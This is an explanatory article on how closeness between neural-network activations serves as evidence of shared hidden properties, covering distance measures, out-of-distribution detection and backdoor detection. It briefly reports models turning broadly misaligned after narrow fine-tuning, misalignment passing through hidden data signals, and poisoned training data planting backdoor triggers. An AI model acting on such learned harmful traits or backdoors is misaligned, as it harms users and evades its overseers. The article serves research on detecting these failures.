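# Representation geometry as evidence of which inputs share hidden properties

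## What does it mean for two inputs to be close inside a model?

Representation geometry is the arrangement of the vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs, meaning which vectors lie close together, which lie far apart, and along what directions they differ. Researchers treat this arrangement as evidence about the inputs. When two documents have nearby vectors in a trained model, they probably have something in common, possibly something that no label records. Search engines rely on a version of this reasoning, as do attempts to find the training examples behind a model's bad behavior. How far the reasoning holds depends on several details, including what "near" means.

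### From an input to a vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers then recomputes the vector at every token position, mixing in information from other positions, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, so a 200-token text in a model with 36 layers yields 7,200 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long. Comparing whole texts requires reducing these to one vector per text, called an embedding, which is usually the activation at the last token or an average over all positions.

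Two measures of closeness are standard. The Euclidean distance between vectors x and y is the length of the straight line between them:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, where ‖x‖ stands for the length of x:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it ignores length. If every vector has length one, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance return the same nearest neighbors in the same order. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves this by showing that the squared distance is then 2(1 − cos). For vectors of unequal length, the two measures can disagree.

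Training sets the model's parameters, which determine what each layer computes. A loss function measures how bad the model's prediction is on an example. The gradient of the loss is a vector that gives how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameters in many small steps in the opposite direction. One can also take a gradient with respect to activations. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller, more specialized dataset.

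Nearest-neighbor detection flags an input as unfamiliar when even the closest training inputs are far away. The usual measure of how well a score, such as this distance, separates two groups is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case (here, an unfamiliar input) above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the score is useless, and 0 means it puts every pair in the wrong order.

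### Why closeness might be evidence

A hidden property of an input is a feature that affects the model's behavior but isn't labeled. For example, if a company fine-tunes a chatbot on a thousand medical answers labeled only by specialty, and forty of them contain subtly dangerous advice, the danger is a hidden property of those forty answers.

There is decent reason to expect a hidden property of the input to affect a model's activations. Training favors computing whatever helps prediction. Text that follows dangerous advice differs from text that follows sound advice, so a good predictor needs some internal difference between the two. Training does seem to produce this kind of structure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared pairs of related concepts inside several models. In the small language model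 Qwen2-0.5B, related concepts were closer together than expected by chance at all five layers tested. In FLAN-T5, they were closer at the first and last layers tested. In copies of the same two models with random weights, none of 20 tests found this effect. However, near-synonyms with different spellings were reliably close in only one of the four trained models, which suggests that much of the closeness came from words appearing in the same contexts rather than having the same meaning.

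To get from "these two inputs are close" to "these two inputs share the hidden property", three premises have to hold:

1. The model represents the property, so that activations differ systematically between inputs that have it and inputs that lack it.
2. The chosen distance gives that difference enough weight to affect which inputs come out as neighbors.
3. No other shared feature, such as topic or language, explains the closeness.

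### An example in three coordinates

Suppose a layer has three coordinates, one each for topic, format and trait, where the trait is the hidden property. The input of interest is at (4, 1, 1). One candidate neighbor, at (4, 1, 0), has the same topic and format but lacks the trait. Another, at (1, 1, 1), has a different topic but shares the trait. The first is closer, at a distance of 1 compared with 3. If the topic coordinate of all three inputs is multiplied by 0.1, the second becomes closer, because its distance falls to 0.3 while the first stays at 1.

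| Candidate | Distance | Cosine | Distance, topic × 0.1 | Cosine, topic × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0), no trait | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (1, 1, 1), has trait | 3 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.98 |

The rescaling changes the nearest neighbor by either measure. As a detector of the trait, closeness to (4, 1, 1) has an AUROC of 0 before the rescaling and 1 after it, though the test set is only one pair. The model represents the trait perfectly in both cases, and its outputs are also identical if the next layer multiplies the topic coordinate by 10 before using it.

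That last point is general. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) considers models that score each possible answer by combining a vector for the input with a vector for the answer. If two such models give identical probabilities, and one of them uses a sufficiently varied set of vectors, their input vectors match up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch one axis and squash another, as happened to the topic coordinate. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) adds that separately trained models almost never match exactly in practice, so the theorem is an idealization, but a model's behavior alone still does not determine which inputs are close inside it.

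### The trouble with cosine similarity

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyzes the same problem in recommender systems. The models it studies give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two, the sum of coordinate-by-coordinate products. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by ten and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by ten leaves every dot product unchanged. Under one common training objective, it also leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine the scaling. But the cosine between two items depends on the scaling. In the most extreme case the paper derives, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. On simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, several reasonable scalings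 of one trained model gave very different results for which items were alike. A different objective, which penalizes user and item vectors separately, does determine the cosines, but it is still an open question whether their values are the right ones.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, because different layers may be regularized differently (regularization penalties keep parameters small), and each kind of regularization implies its own scaling.

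Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from the training objective. If training keeps every vector at length one, stretching an axis would generally push vectors off the unit sphere, so the axes can no longer be rescaled freely. Many dedicated embedding models are trained this way. But Bouhsine concedes that normalizing vectors after training does not undo a scaling learned during training, and that deep networks have the problem at every layer. The defense is sound for a model built to produce embeddings, but much weaker for activations taken from the middle of a chatbot.

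Measurements on real models fit that division, with exceptions. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested nineteen similarity measures on nineteen text encoders and seven datasets. On the ten encoders that spread their variance over many directions, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. On the nine that concentrated it in a few directions, measures that compare the rank order of coordinates did better than cosine. Most encoders trained for cosine were in the first group, but one of them, E5-Mistral, was in the second, so it is safer to measure an encoder's geometry than to infer it from the training recipe.

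Crowding, technically called anisotropy, can be severe. In GPT-2, a single coordinate out of 768 holds 41% of the variance, and two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report an average of 0.99 between random activations in the much newer Qwen3-8B. Cosine is a sum of contributions from each coordinate, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced the effect to a handful of "rogue" dimensions that dominate the sum. A raw cosine therefore means little without a baseline. In an example from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), random pairs average 0.99, so a pair at 0.95 is unusually far apart. Word frequency also distorts cosine. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of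 Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine understates the similarity of common words relative to human judgments, even after they controlled for words with several meanings.

### Layer, position, averaging and centering

To measure the distance between two inputs, researchers must first choose a vector to represent each one, including which layer to take it from, and they often choose by habit. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared all the layers of three models on a standard set of embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the final one, by between 2% and 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

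Averaging activations over token positions can make unrelated inputs look close. Cárdenas Piepereit first averaged over all tokens and got cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, because the first token's activation was so large that it swamped the rest. Dropping that token fixed the problem. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes the same kind of activation in Qwen3-4B, where past a certain layer one token's vector becomes enormous and points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. If one shared vector has length 1,000 and nine others have length 10 each, the nine together can tilt the average by at most about five degrees, so any two such averages have a cosine of at least 0.98.

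In other models, averaging makes unrelated inputs look less alike. Mamba models carry a running state through the text and have no direct access to earlier tokens. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between the final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats and quantum mechanics. Averaging the same model's token outputs for each sentence instead gave 0.453.

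Centering means subtracting the average vector of the whole dataset from every vector. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998. Subtracting their mean, (100, 0), turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Their Euclidean distance is still 2, because centering shifts all points equally, so Euclidean neighbors stay the same. Cosine neighbors can change, but they don't always change much. Holmström and colleagues computed a score from each token's five nearest neighbors by cosine, with and without centering, and across 21 models the score moved by only 0.003 on average. Inflated cosines don't always come with a distorted ranking of neighbors.

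A stronger repair is to delete the few directions that carry most of the variance. When Parupudi removed the top ten from the crowded encoders, the rank correlation between cosine and the datasets' similarity labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. As a control, removing ten random directions barely changed the rival measures' advantage over cosine. On the well-spread encoders, however, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions carried real information. Keeping only the top directions can also discard information. At some layers of Qwen3, BLOOM and SmolLM3, Holmström and colleagues could not recover a text's language from the directions that held 98% of the variance, but they recovered it with 96–99% accuracy from the remaining directions. Researchers looking for an unlabeled property therefore cannot know in advance whether the top directions or the remaining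 ones encode it.

### Loud features and quiet ones

Even when the layer and distance are chosen sensibly, training gives some features a larger share of the variance in a model's representations than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent facts about a string of 32 bits: an easy one, the value of a single bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and had a separate output for each, so neither feature mattered more to the task. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%, according to a later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

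When the layer's activations are plotted along their two main directions, they form two clean clusters, separated by the easy feature. The network had also learned the hard feature. In the 2024 experiments, shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one. But an input's neighbors would mostly share its value of the easy feature, so an observer might conclude that the network had never learned the hard one. More common features and those learned earlier also accounted for more of the variance. There were exceptions, and in some image networks shape accounted for more variance than color, even though shape was the slowest feature to learn. The general pattern is a problem for detecting hidden properties, because a trait that is rare, subtle and learned late in fine-tuning tends to account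 for little of the variance.

The loud feature may also be one that nobody cares about. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, point out that embeddings pick up incidental signals such as source and language because those signals help with the training objective. That is the very argument for expecting hidden properties in the activations, and it works just as well for nuisances. In simplified form, write each embedding as a content part z plus a source part c. The dot product of two documents is then

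$$(z_1+c_1)\cdot(z_2+c_2)=z_1\cdot z_2+z_1\cdot c_2+c_1\cdot z_2+c_1\cdot c_2$$

and only the first term on the right compares content. Fan and colleagues tested this on summaries of Swiss court decisions, each available in several languages. With one multilingual embedding model, a summary's nearest neighbor was its German or Italian counterpart only 18% of the time. After they erased the directions that linearly predict language, the figure was 83%. The content had been in the embeddings all along, under a louder signal.

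Their method needs a label for the nuisance it erases, and their attempts to generate such labels automatically brought no measurable gain. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) cites a less obvious nuisance, the tendency of retrieval systems to favor text written by language models over comparable human text. In a fine-tuning set that mixes the two, examples could be close together just because they have the same kind of author.

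### Sharing a feature, using it, teaching it

Even when measured well, closeness can show only that two inputs share a feature, not that the model uses it. Researchers usually look for a feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations. A probe can recover information that is present in the activations but doesn't reach the output. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer on 74% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly.

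*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe on the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features. The features that best matched the probe and the features to which the model's behavior was most sensitive overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features from both groups flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, while deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer activations between images changed the count, though probes could read little about the count from them.

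The distance between two activations in a finished model also doesn't show whether training on one example caused the model's behavior on the other. Suppose a fine-tuning set includes a recipe in French, and the finished model answers a question in French. The two texts share a feature that the model uses, but the model could already write French before it trained on the recipe. To know whether the recipe taught the behavior, we need to know what the model would have done without it. The direct test is to remove the example, train again and compare the results. Influence functions estimate the difference from gradients, without retraining.

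Two recent findings make it urgent to understand what training data teaches a model, because in both the data looks little like the behavior it produces. One is emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it could then claim, in contexts unrelated to coding, that humans should be enslaved.

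In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait by training on teacher outputs that appear unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences can also transmit misalignment, even after numbers with negative associations, such as 666, are removed.

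## Does distance from the training data show that an input is new?

If nearby activations suggest that two inputs have something in common, then an input whose activations are far from those of every training example should be unlike anything the model has learned from. People running a classifier could therefore use distance to detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, an image classifier trained only on images of animals will still give a photograph of a bus an animal label, often with high confidence. The photograph is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution, or familiar.

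Some OOD inputs, like the bus, belong to a class that the model has no label for, which is called a semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the label stays the same but the appearance changes, as when a cartoon cat replaces a photographed one. The tests in this literature mostly involve semantic shifts, which researchers divide loosely into near OOD and far OOD. For a model trained on dog breeds, a wolf is near OOD and a page of handwritten digits is far OOD.

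### Mahalanobis distance

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the standard form of the older method, which dates from 2018. The method uses a classifier's features, the activations φ(x) in the last layer before the output. Its score can also flag inputs that a model processes by an unusual mechanism.

1. Average the features of the training examples in each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
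2. Subtract from each training example the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from what remains. It records how much features vary within classes, and in which directions.
3. For a new input x, compute the squared distance to every class mean, scaled by the covariance, and keep the smallest:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

4. Flag the input as OOD if d(x) exceeds a threshold, usually the value that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass.

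Multiplying by the inverse of Σ divides the squared distance along each axis by the variance along that axis. Suppose the features have variance 100 along one axis and variance 1 along another. A point 10 units from the class mean along the first axis scores 10²/100 = 1. A point only 4 units away along the second scores 4²/1 = 16, so it counts as much more unusual.

The usual measure of error is FPR95, the percentage of OOD inputs that pass as familiar at the 95% threshold. A lower FPR95 is better.

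The formula assumes that every class is a Gaussian cloud with the same shape. Müller and Hein tested this assumption on several image classifiers. If it were true, feature vectors within a class would all have about the same length, because the length of a Gaussian vector barely varies in high dimensions. In the model SwinV2-B, lengths varied far more than that. Longer vectors got higher scores whether or not the image was familiar, so OOD images with short feature vectors went undetected. Even plain black images often go undetected because they produce small activations. On the OOD image set NINCO, SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 58.2%. Another model, whose features fit the Gaussian assumption well, had 31.3%, even though it was a less accurate classifier.

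### Deep nearest neighbors

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used a method that doesn't assume the features of each class follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. The features they examined failed a standard statistical test of normality.

1. Divide the feature vector of every training example by its length, and store the results.
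2. Do the same for the new input, giving z.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector, sort the distances, and take the k-th smallest:

$$r_k(z)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|$$

4. Flag the input if r_k(z) exceeds the value that lets 95% of familiar inputs pass.

The threshold depends only on familiar data, so setting it doesn't require guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and k = 1,000 for the much larger ImageNet. Dividing by length improved FPR95 by about 61% in their ImageNet tests.

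They compared the two methods on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, with five other image collections as OOD data. The last column shows the nearest-neighbor method on a second network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart.

| OOD images | Mahalanobis, FPR95 | Nearest neighbor, FPR95 | Nearest neighbor after contrastive training, FPR95 |
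|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.24% | 27.97% | 2.42% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.73% | 18.50% | 1.78% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.02% | 24.68% | 20.06% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% | 8.09% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.50% | 47.84% | 23.02% |
| Average | 37.94% | 29.15% | 11.07% |

The nearest-neighbor method had the lower average error, and the paper made it a standard baseline. But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections and had the higher average only because of the other two, so which distance worked better depended on the new images. Contrastive training reduced error more than the choice of distance did, cutting the nearest-neighbor error by 18 points, while switching from Mahalanobis to nearest neighbors had cut the error by 9. A Mahalanobis-style detector on the contrastive network had an average FPR95 of 16.52%, much closer to the nearest-neighbor result.

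Even a detector with a good FPR95 raises a lot of false alarms when new inputs are rare. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 29% catches about 7 of them but also flags about 50 of the 990 familiar inputs.

### The guarantee and its assumption

Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule is optimal in a certain sense. Let a fraction ε of test inputs be OOD, and suppose the goal is to accept an input when the probability that it is familiar is at least β. If p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and OOD features, Bayes' rule says to accept z when

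$$p_{in}(z)\;\ge\;\frac{\beta\,\varepsilon}{(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon)}\;p_{out}(z)$$

Nobody knows either density, but the neighbors give an estimate of the first. If k of the n training vectors lie within a distance r_k of z, then the density around z is roughly

$$\hat p_{in}(z)=\frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k^{\,m-1}}$$

where m is the number of feature coordinates and c is a constant. For the second density, the theorem assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere that familiar inputs are scarce, and never appear where familiar inputs are common. The right-hand side of the inequality is then a constant wherever OOD inputs can occur, so a threshold on density is the same thing as a threshold on r_k, and the nearest-neighbor rule makes exactly the decisions of the estimated Bayes rule.

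The result depends mostly on this assumption, which excludes OOD inputs whose features lie among those of familiar inputs. A distance measure would miss those inputs.

### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such inputs are common and that no adjustment to the formula will fix the problem. A distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, but people want to know whether the input came from a different distribution. An input can meet one condition without the other because a classifier learns whatever separates its own classes. A model that only has to tell trucks from cars does not need to learn what makes a dog different from either.

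Li and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a network trained on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Training had never required the network to learn features that distinguish the two.

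For larger models, Li and colleagues split the error of Mahalanobis distance into parts. For each combination of four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three OOD datasets, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, is given labeled features of both familiar and OOD images. On the harder datasets the oracle still made errors on held-out images. Li and colleagues regard those errors as irreducible because the features of the two kinds of image coincide, although a curved boundary might separate them better than a linear one. This part of the error falls slowly as models get larger. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand, the oracle error was still over 5% for a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data.

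Another part of the error arises because the features that carry the difference are mixed in with many that don't. Li and colleagues computed the principal components of the combined features, which are the directions of greatest variance, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average and, for the two vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The features already contained the information, but the distance gave it too little weight, so the second of the three premises behind inferring shared properties from closeness failed.

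The right components depend on the new data. For one of the transformers, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but made it significantly worse on photographs of textures and on the nature photographs in iNaturalist. A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why it matters to know about the new data. In it, familiar values center on 0 and new values on 2, both with variance 1. Distance from 0 correctly describes how familiar a value is, but ranking values from lowest to highest separates the two groups better, because a value of −3 is far from 0 and still much more likely to be familiar than new. There is no reason to choose that ranking without already knowing that the new values tend to be higher.

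Lee and Kang (2026) measured the failure to transfer in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They fitted a linear detector to the features of familiar images and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same OOD datasets and on images from OOD datasets not used in fitting. Across eleven ImageNet classifiers, average AUROC was 0.989 on the seen datasets and 0.917 on the unseen ones. A distance-based score that was not fitted to OOD data reached 0.891, so about a quarter of the fitted detector's apparent gain carried over to unseen datasets. With classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the fitted detector fell from 0.945 on seen datasets to 0.747 on unseen ones, which is worse than the unfitted score's 0.808.

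The same result weakens the oracle comparison. An oracle trained on ImageNet-OOD features can learn to recognize that particular dataset, so its lead over a real detector partly reflects information unavailable to any detector in advance. The gap therefore overstates how much a better distance measure could improve detection.

Training the classifier itself on examples of new inputs has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class meaning "anything else". The network assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but did not do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

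### What the defenders can say

Distance-based detectors work well on distant inputs, and several of their faults can be fixed. Müller and Hein fix Mahalanobis distance by dividing every feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, as the nearest-neighbor method already does. For SwinV2-B, this roughly halved the mismatch between individual class variances and the shared covariance. It consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models, and with it the best model reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO.

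Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, corrected the stored training features instead. They found that a few training examples with extreme values in some coordinates lie closer to near-OOD inputs than to typical familiar ones, which makes new inputs look familiar. Their method computes each coordinate's mean and a cutoff that most training examples fall within, then moves any value beyond the cutoff back to it. For nearest-neighbor detection, this lowered FPR95 from 30.40% to 24.75% on iNaturalist, their near-OOD dataset. On the textures, their far-OOD dataset, the uncorrected method already had an FPR95 of 15.57%.

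Both repairs help a detector make better use of the features it has. Neither would help with the dogs and cats, whose features coincide.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, analyze when a learner that sees only familiar samples can detect OOD inputs. Such a learner can fail even if familiar and OOD inputs never overlap. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many non-overlapping arrangements, and a learner that tries to guard against all of them has to reject too many familiar inputs.

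If every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept inputs within τ of any training sample and reject the rest. It will accept no OOD inputs and, with enough samples, will accept nearly all familiar ones. This is the nearest-neighbor detector with k = 1, threshold τ and no normalization. The number of samples needed depends on the distribution, so Garov and Chaudhuri call the problem non-uniformly learnable. If the region of familiar inputs also has a known maximum width, one sample size is enough for every distribution that meets these conditions, and the problem is uniformly learnable.

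Near-OOD inputs, for which there is no guaranteed gap, are learnable too if one of the two densities can't change abruptly. The precise requirement is a Hölder condition,

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le C\,\|x-y\|^{\gamma}$$

with C and γ known in advance. If the OOD density f obeys it and is zero at every familiar input, then it must stay small just outside the familiar region, so few OOD inputs fall in a small enough ball around a training sample. If the familiar density obeys it, the learner can instead estimate that density and accept only the regions where it is high.

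These theorems and the critique are compatible. The theorems establish that separation in the space where the detector measures distance is enough for detection. Li and colleagues' dog example shows that training a classifier doesn't guarantee separation in its feature space. Testing is the only way to find out whether a particular model separates a particular kind of new input, and nobody can test for kinds they haven't thought of.

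### Familiar backgrounds

An input can also look familiar because of a feature that is irrelevant to the task. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where the background usually matched the bird. Such spurious correlations are common in real data. Their out-of-distribution inputs were water and land scenes that contained neither kind of bird.

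With a detector based on the classifier's outputs, FPR95 on these empty scenes rose from 59.89% when half the birds had a matching background to 74.39% when 90% did. The estimates are rough, with a standard deviation of about 12 points over four runs. The classifier's labels explain the errors, since it put 93.9% of the empty water scenes in the waterbird class.

The contrast is clearest for Mahalanobis distance. When 70% of the training birds had a matching background, its FPR95 was 0.80% on unrelated images, such as house numbers, and 69.35% on the empty scenes. The pattern was the same for a gray-hair classifier trained on portraits in which most gray-haired people were men. FPR95 was 2.33% on unrelated images and 78.75% on bald men, who had no hair to classify. A detector can therefore be nearly perfect on a standard benchmark and still miss most new inputs that share a background or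 other incidental feature with the training data.

### Distances at work on computer code

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) applies a calibrated distance to models that read C or C++ code and predict whether it has a security vulnerability. The data consist of pairs, each with a vulnerable function and the same function after a programmer patched it. The two versions share most of their text but differ in whether they have the vulnerability.

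One study took embeddings from CodeBERT, a language model for code, and whitened them, which means rotating and rescaling the space so that every direction has the same variance. It then scored each input by its cosine distance to the nearest training example. This score separated familiar code from three kinds of unfamiliar code (new projects, later vulnerabilities and new patterns of repair) with a mean AUROC of 0.739. The best figure without whitening was 0.710, and a simplified Mahalanobis distance reached 0.547. The 0.739 is the best result among many combinations of model, layer and k, and the average for whitened embeddings was 0.613.

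Whitening helped here, but the equivalent step hurt in one of Li and colleagues' experiments. Using ImageNet features, they gradually replaced Σ in the Mahalanobis formula with a matrix that weights all directions equally, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved throughout. Balachandran (2026) offers an explanation in *Decodable but Not Detectable*: whitening shrinks the directions in which familiar data vary most, so it hurts detection when familiar and new inputs differ along those directions.

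Distance also predicted errors to some extent. Ievtushenko and colleagues sorted the test functions by distance into ten equal groups, and the accuracy of a classifier built on CodeBERT fell from 83.4% in the nearest group to 47.9% in the farthest, where guessing would get 50%. Distance only weakly predicted which individual functions the classifier would get wrong, with an AUROC of only 0.593. The classifier was also less accurate on code from unfamiliar projects (51.7%) than on vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 (57.4%), even though the 2024 vulnerabilities were farthest from the training data on average.

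Among functions that programmers had already repaired, the classifier wrongly reported a vulnerability in 58.8% of those closest to vulnerable training examples, relative to their distance from patched ones, and in 9.4% of those farthest away. The closest functions lay near vulnerable code because they resembled it in almost every respect except the vulnerability itself. Anyone who took their position as evidence of a shared flaw would have made the same mistake as the classifier.

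### When the hidden property is already in the training data

In all of these tests, the inputs to be detected come from outside the training data. Finding the forty dangerous answers in a training set of a thousand medical ones is a different problem. Each dangerous answer is itself a training example, so its distance from the training data is zero, and the other dangerous answers may be close by.

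Balachandran ran into this situation by accident while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector masked parts of a network, recorded how the network's internal vectors responded, and computed a Mahalanobis distance from the responses. Office memos were supposed to be the new class, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, so it tended to rate memos as more familiar than other documents. Ordinary distances between embeddings also did poorly, with AUROCs of 0.555 for Mahalanobis and 0.634 for nearest neighbors. Yet a linear classifier trained with labels on the same recorded responses separated memos from the rest perfectly. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and those of the two embedding distances rose to 0.937 and 0.924.

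So a network can represent a group of examples well even when distance from its training data doesn't distinguish that group. Removing the group from the reference data fixes this, but requires knowing which examples to remove. A reference set known to be clean would avoid the problem, and embedding distances did well when document classes were properly excluded, scoring 0.85 to 0.94. They can still fail when the new class is very similar to the old ones. When Balachandran held out a group about Macintosh hardware from a collection of newsgroup posts, no detector that worked without labels scored above 0.60, although a classifier with labels reached 0.88.

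A large distance from the training data is decent evidence that an input has unusual features, but it doesn't show which features are unusual or whether they matter. We can infer much less from a small distance, because the input may share the property of interest with its neighbors, it may share only an image background with them, or the model may never have learned to tell them apart.

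## Do similar activations mean that the model used the same mechanism?

Two inputs can have similar activations, and even lead to the same output, though the model processed them differently. An image classifier might label one photograph "airplane" because it shows wings, and another because it has a colored pixel in one corner that someone secretly trained the classifier to associate with airplanes. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to tell such cases apart. Given trusted examples that the model handles normally, a detector should flag any output that the model produced for an unusual reason, even if the output looks normal.

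Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. In its main example, a model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. On the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a good fake, the model may predict the same images, but the normal explanation no longer applies. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a model can process an unusual input in the normal way or an innocuous one abnormally.

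ARC hoped to find an explanation of the model's behavior on the trusted set and then check whether it also covers a new output. But ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation", and the experiments since then have relied on statistical substitutes. Most of these experiments use backdoors, which ARC recommended as a test case. A backdoored model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as the colored pixel, so researchers know which mechanism produced each output.

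### Spectral signatures

The geometric approach to backdoors predates the term "mechanistic anomaly detection". In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried to find poisoned training examples, which an attacker adds to create a backdoor. They put a small mark on CIFAR-10 images from one class and gave those images the label of another class. The poisoned images were mixed into the training data, like the forty dangerous medical answers, and the method needs no clean reference set.

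1. Train a network on all the data, including the poisoned examples.
2. For each label, take the activations R(x) of every example at a late layer and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v along which these centered activations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared position along that direction, remove the examples with the highest scores, and train a new network on the rest:

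$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The method relies on the poisoned group being far enough from the others to determine the main direction of variation. If a fraction ε of a label's examples are poisoned, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, then a sufficient condition for separating them is

$$\|\mu_{clean}-\mu_{poisoned}\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

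The two averages must be about 11σ apart if 5% of the data is poisoned and about 24σ apart if only 1% is, because a smaller group adds less variance.

In Tran and colleagues' main experiments with 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, at most 7 poisoned images remained after the removal step. With 250 poisoned images, up to 57 remained. In both cases, the retrained network gave images with the trigger the attacker's label about as rarely as a network that had never been trained on poisoned data. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, so training had amplified the difference between poisoned and clean images. The procedure still worked after they merged cats and dogs into one class to make the clean images more varied.

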